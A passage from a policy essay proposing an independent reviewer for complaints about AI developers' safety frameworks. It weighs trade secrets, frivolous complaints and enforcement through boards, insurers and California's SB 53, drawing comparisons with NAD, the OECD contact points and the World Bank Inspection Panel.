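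BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) is more hopeful about self-regulation, provided that it includes clear standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs runs NAD, so it has an interest in the approach it recommends. The paper's distinction between voluntary review and accountability is still fair, because the federal government can test a model under a voluntary agreement and learn a great deal about it without anyone checking whether the developer kept its public promises.

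### Trade secrets

A company may have good reasons to keep its test results from rivals and from people who would misuse them. The National Advertising Division handles a milder version of this problem by letting an advertiser submit confidential data that the challenger sees only in summary. The reviewer of a safety framework could likewise read the full record and publish the conclusion.

How much confidentiality limits what the public learns depends on the complaint. The reviewer can settle the dispute over the missing rating by stating whether the company made a rating and, if so, when and what it was. That information wouldn't help a competitor build a model. A complaint that the tests were too weak is harder to settle openly, because the details of the tests are the evidence. The reviewer would then have to tell readers which conclusions rest on material they can't see, as METR did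 at Anthropic.

The reviewer should make the final decision about what to withhold from a finding, because a company that controlled the redactions could remove embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones. A workable rule would let the company propose deletions and have the reviewer accept or refuse each one.

### Frivolous complaints

A free procedure open to everyone will attract weak complaints, and people can now use AI to write them in minutes. The contact points partly address this problem by screening complaints. They received 120 in 2025, more than twice the previous record, and 71% came from individuals. They accepted 39% of the individual complaints they closed that year, compared with 86% of those from nongovernmental organisations. The OECD thinks individuals may have trouble building a case and may not understand what the contact points can do. That explanation is probably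 more accurate than assuming their complaints are frivolous.

Numbered commitments would make weak complaints much easier to reject. The reviewer could reject any complaint that doesn't name a commitment and give some evidence of a breach, and could combine complaints about the same release. A short form with a field for the commitment and another for the evidence would also help inexperienced people file good complaints. A high fee like NAD's would reduce the number of complaints further, but it would mostly keep out researchers and small watchdogs.

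Other problems are more likely than a flood of complaints. Most people will never read a safety framework, and the contact points, which cover nearly every industry in 52 countries, averaged fewer than three complaints each in their busiest year.

### Findings that companies ignore

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can ignore an unfavourable finding. In 2025 the fast-fashion retailer Shein disputed the French contact point's conclusion that it had not followed several of the OECD guidelines. Even the Inspection Panel can't always change a project, though its findings go to a board with power over the Bank. In 2000, after a critical Panel report on a plan to resettle poor farmers in a traditionally Tibetan area, China withdrew its request for the Bank's money and said it would pay for the project itself.

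A finding can still have effects years later. Bonsucro and the groups that had complained about it could not agree during mediation, but they reopened talks in January 2025, three years after the British ruling, and then settled the underlying dispute. Three years is too long, however, to wait for a company to test a model already in use.

The procedure would therefore work best if someone with power over the company used the findings. The reviewer could send every unresolved breach to the company's board and, as NAD does, to the FTC. An insurer or a large customer could require by contract that the developer act on findings or explain publicly why it won't. Marchant's indirect enforcers could then rely on the reviewer's findings, whereas at present an insurer that wanted to enforce a safety framework would have to investigate the developer itself.

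SB 53 may offer a stronger way to enforce a complaint procedure. If a large developer put the procedure in the framework it publishes under the act, missing the 30-day deadline or shutting out the reviewer could violate the act. A court would still have to agree that the procedure is part of the company's approach to catastrophic risk, which seems likely because the act requires frameworks to cover internal governance. The company could later delete the procedure, but that would not let it escape a complaint about a model it had already released.

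A cautious company lawyer might advise against adopting the procedure because of that legal exposure. The first company to adopt it would probably need a reward, such as a lower insurance premium or an advantage in government contracts, or a rule requiring its competitors to do the same.
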